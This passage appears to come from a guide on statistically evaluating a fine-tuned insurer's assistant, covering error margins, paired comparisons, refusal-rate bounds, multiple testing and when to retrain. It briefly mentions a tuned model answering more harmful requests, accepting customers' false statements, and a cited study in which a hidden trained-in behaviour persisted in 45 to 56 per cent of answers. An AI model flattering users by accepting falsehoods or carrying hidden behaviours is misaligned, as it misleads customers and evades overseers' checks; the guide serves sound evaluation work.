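At 80 per cent accuracy on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. A 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, so the true accuracy could be from 76 to 84 per cent. If the insurer tested two models on separate sets of 400 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a true fall of 1 point would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

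Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which their results differ affect it. If, out of n questions, b change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the fall in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. Suppose that in the insurer's test, 58 of the 2,000 questions changed from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. The fall is 16 questions, or 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.5. This could be chance or a real loss of up to about 1.8 points. On 400 questions with the same rate of change, the standard error would be 1.1 points, so even a 2-point fall could be due to chance.

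The same method applies to the smaller tests. If the tuned model answered eight harmful requests that the original had declined, and declined one that the original had answered, the net change is seven with a standard error of three, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from six to eight wrongly declined requests could easily be due to chance.

If a model answers none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate of answering them could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would matter to a service with many malicious users. With 100 requests, the rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Asking one question 100 times does not replace asking 100 different questions, because a trait that spreads can affect one question and not the next.

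If seven independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 per cent. A borderline failure therefore warrants a second test with new items before anyone retrains the model. A serious failure, such as advice that could injure a customer, needs investigation even if it occurs only once.

### When to stop, retrain or return to a prompt

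During training, the insurer can save a version after every quarter of a pass through the data and run a shortened check on each. It should stop when the style no longer improves by more than the margin of error, and choose the earliest version that is about as good as the best. If the other scores fall before the style is good enough, more training on the same data will probably make things worse. Refusals can weaken near the start of training, so stopping early may not prevent this.

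Retraining makes sense when the failures point to gaps in the training data, as most do in the insurer's results.

| Failure | Change to the training set |
|---|---|
| House style in records and notes | Add those tasks in their normal formats |
| More harmful requests answered | Add refusals, along with harmless requests that resemble the refused ones |
| False statements accepted | Add warm replies that correct the customer |
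| Repeated openings | Add several different replies to common messages |

The insurer should restart training from the original model, because further training on good data can hide a fault without removing it. A lower learning rate is worth trying at the same time. The insurer should use new test messages for the final check, because the old ones influenced the choice of training data and no longer provide an independent test.

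The insurer should return to the prompted model if one or two rounds of this don't produce a version that passes, if the additions weaken the style so much that editors no longer clearly prefer the tuned replies, or if the model shows a disturbing trait that nobody can trace. The approved replies would still be useful as examples in the prompt.

The prompted model needs to pass the same check. Hahm and colleagues replaced the second round of training with an instruction telling their document-trained model to show the first behaviour, and the hidden behaviour still appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers. An instruction to be warm could likewise make the insurer's assistant more agreeable than it should be.
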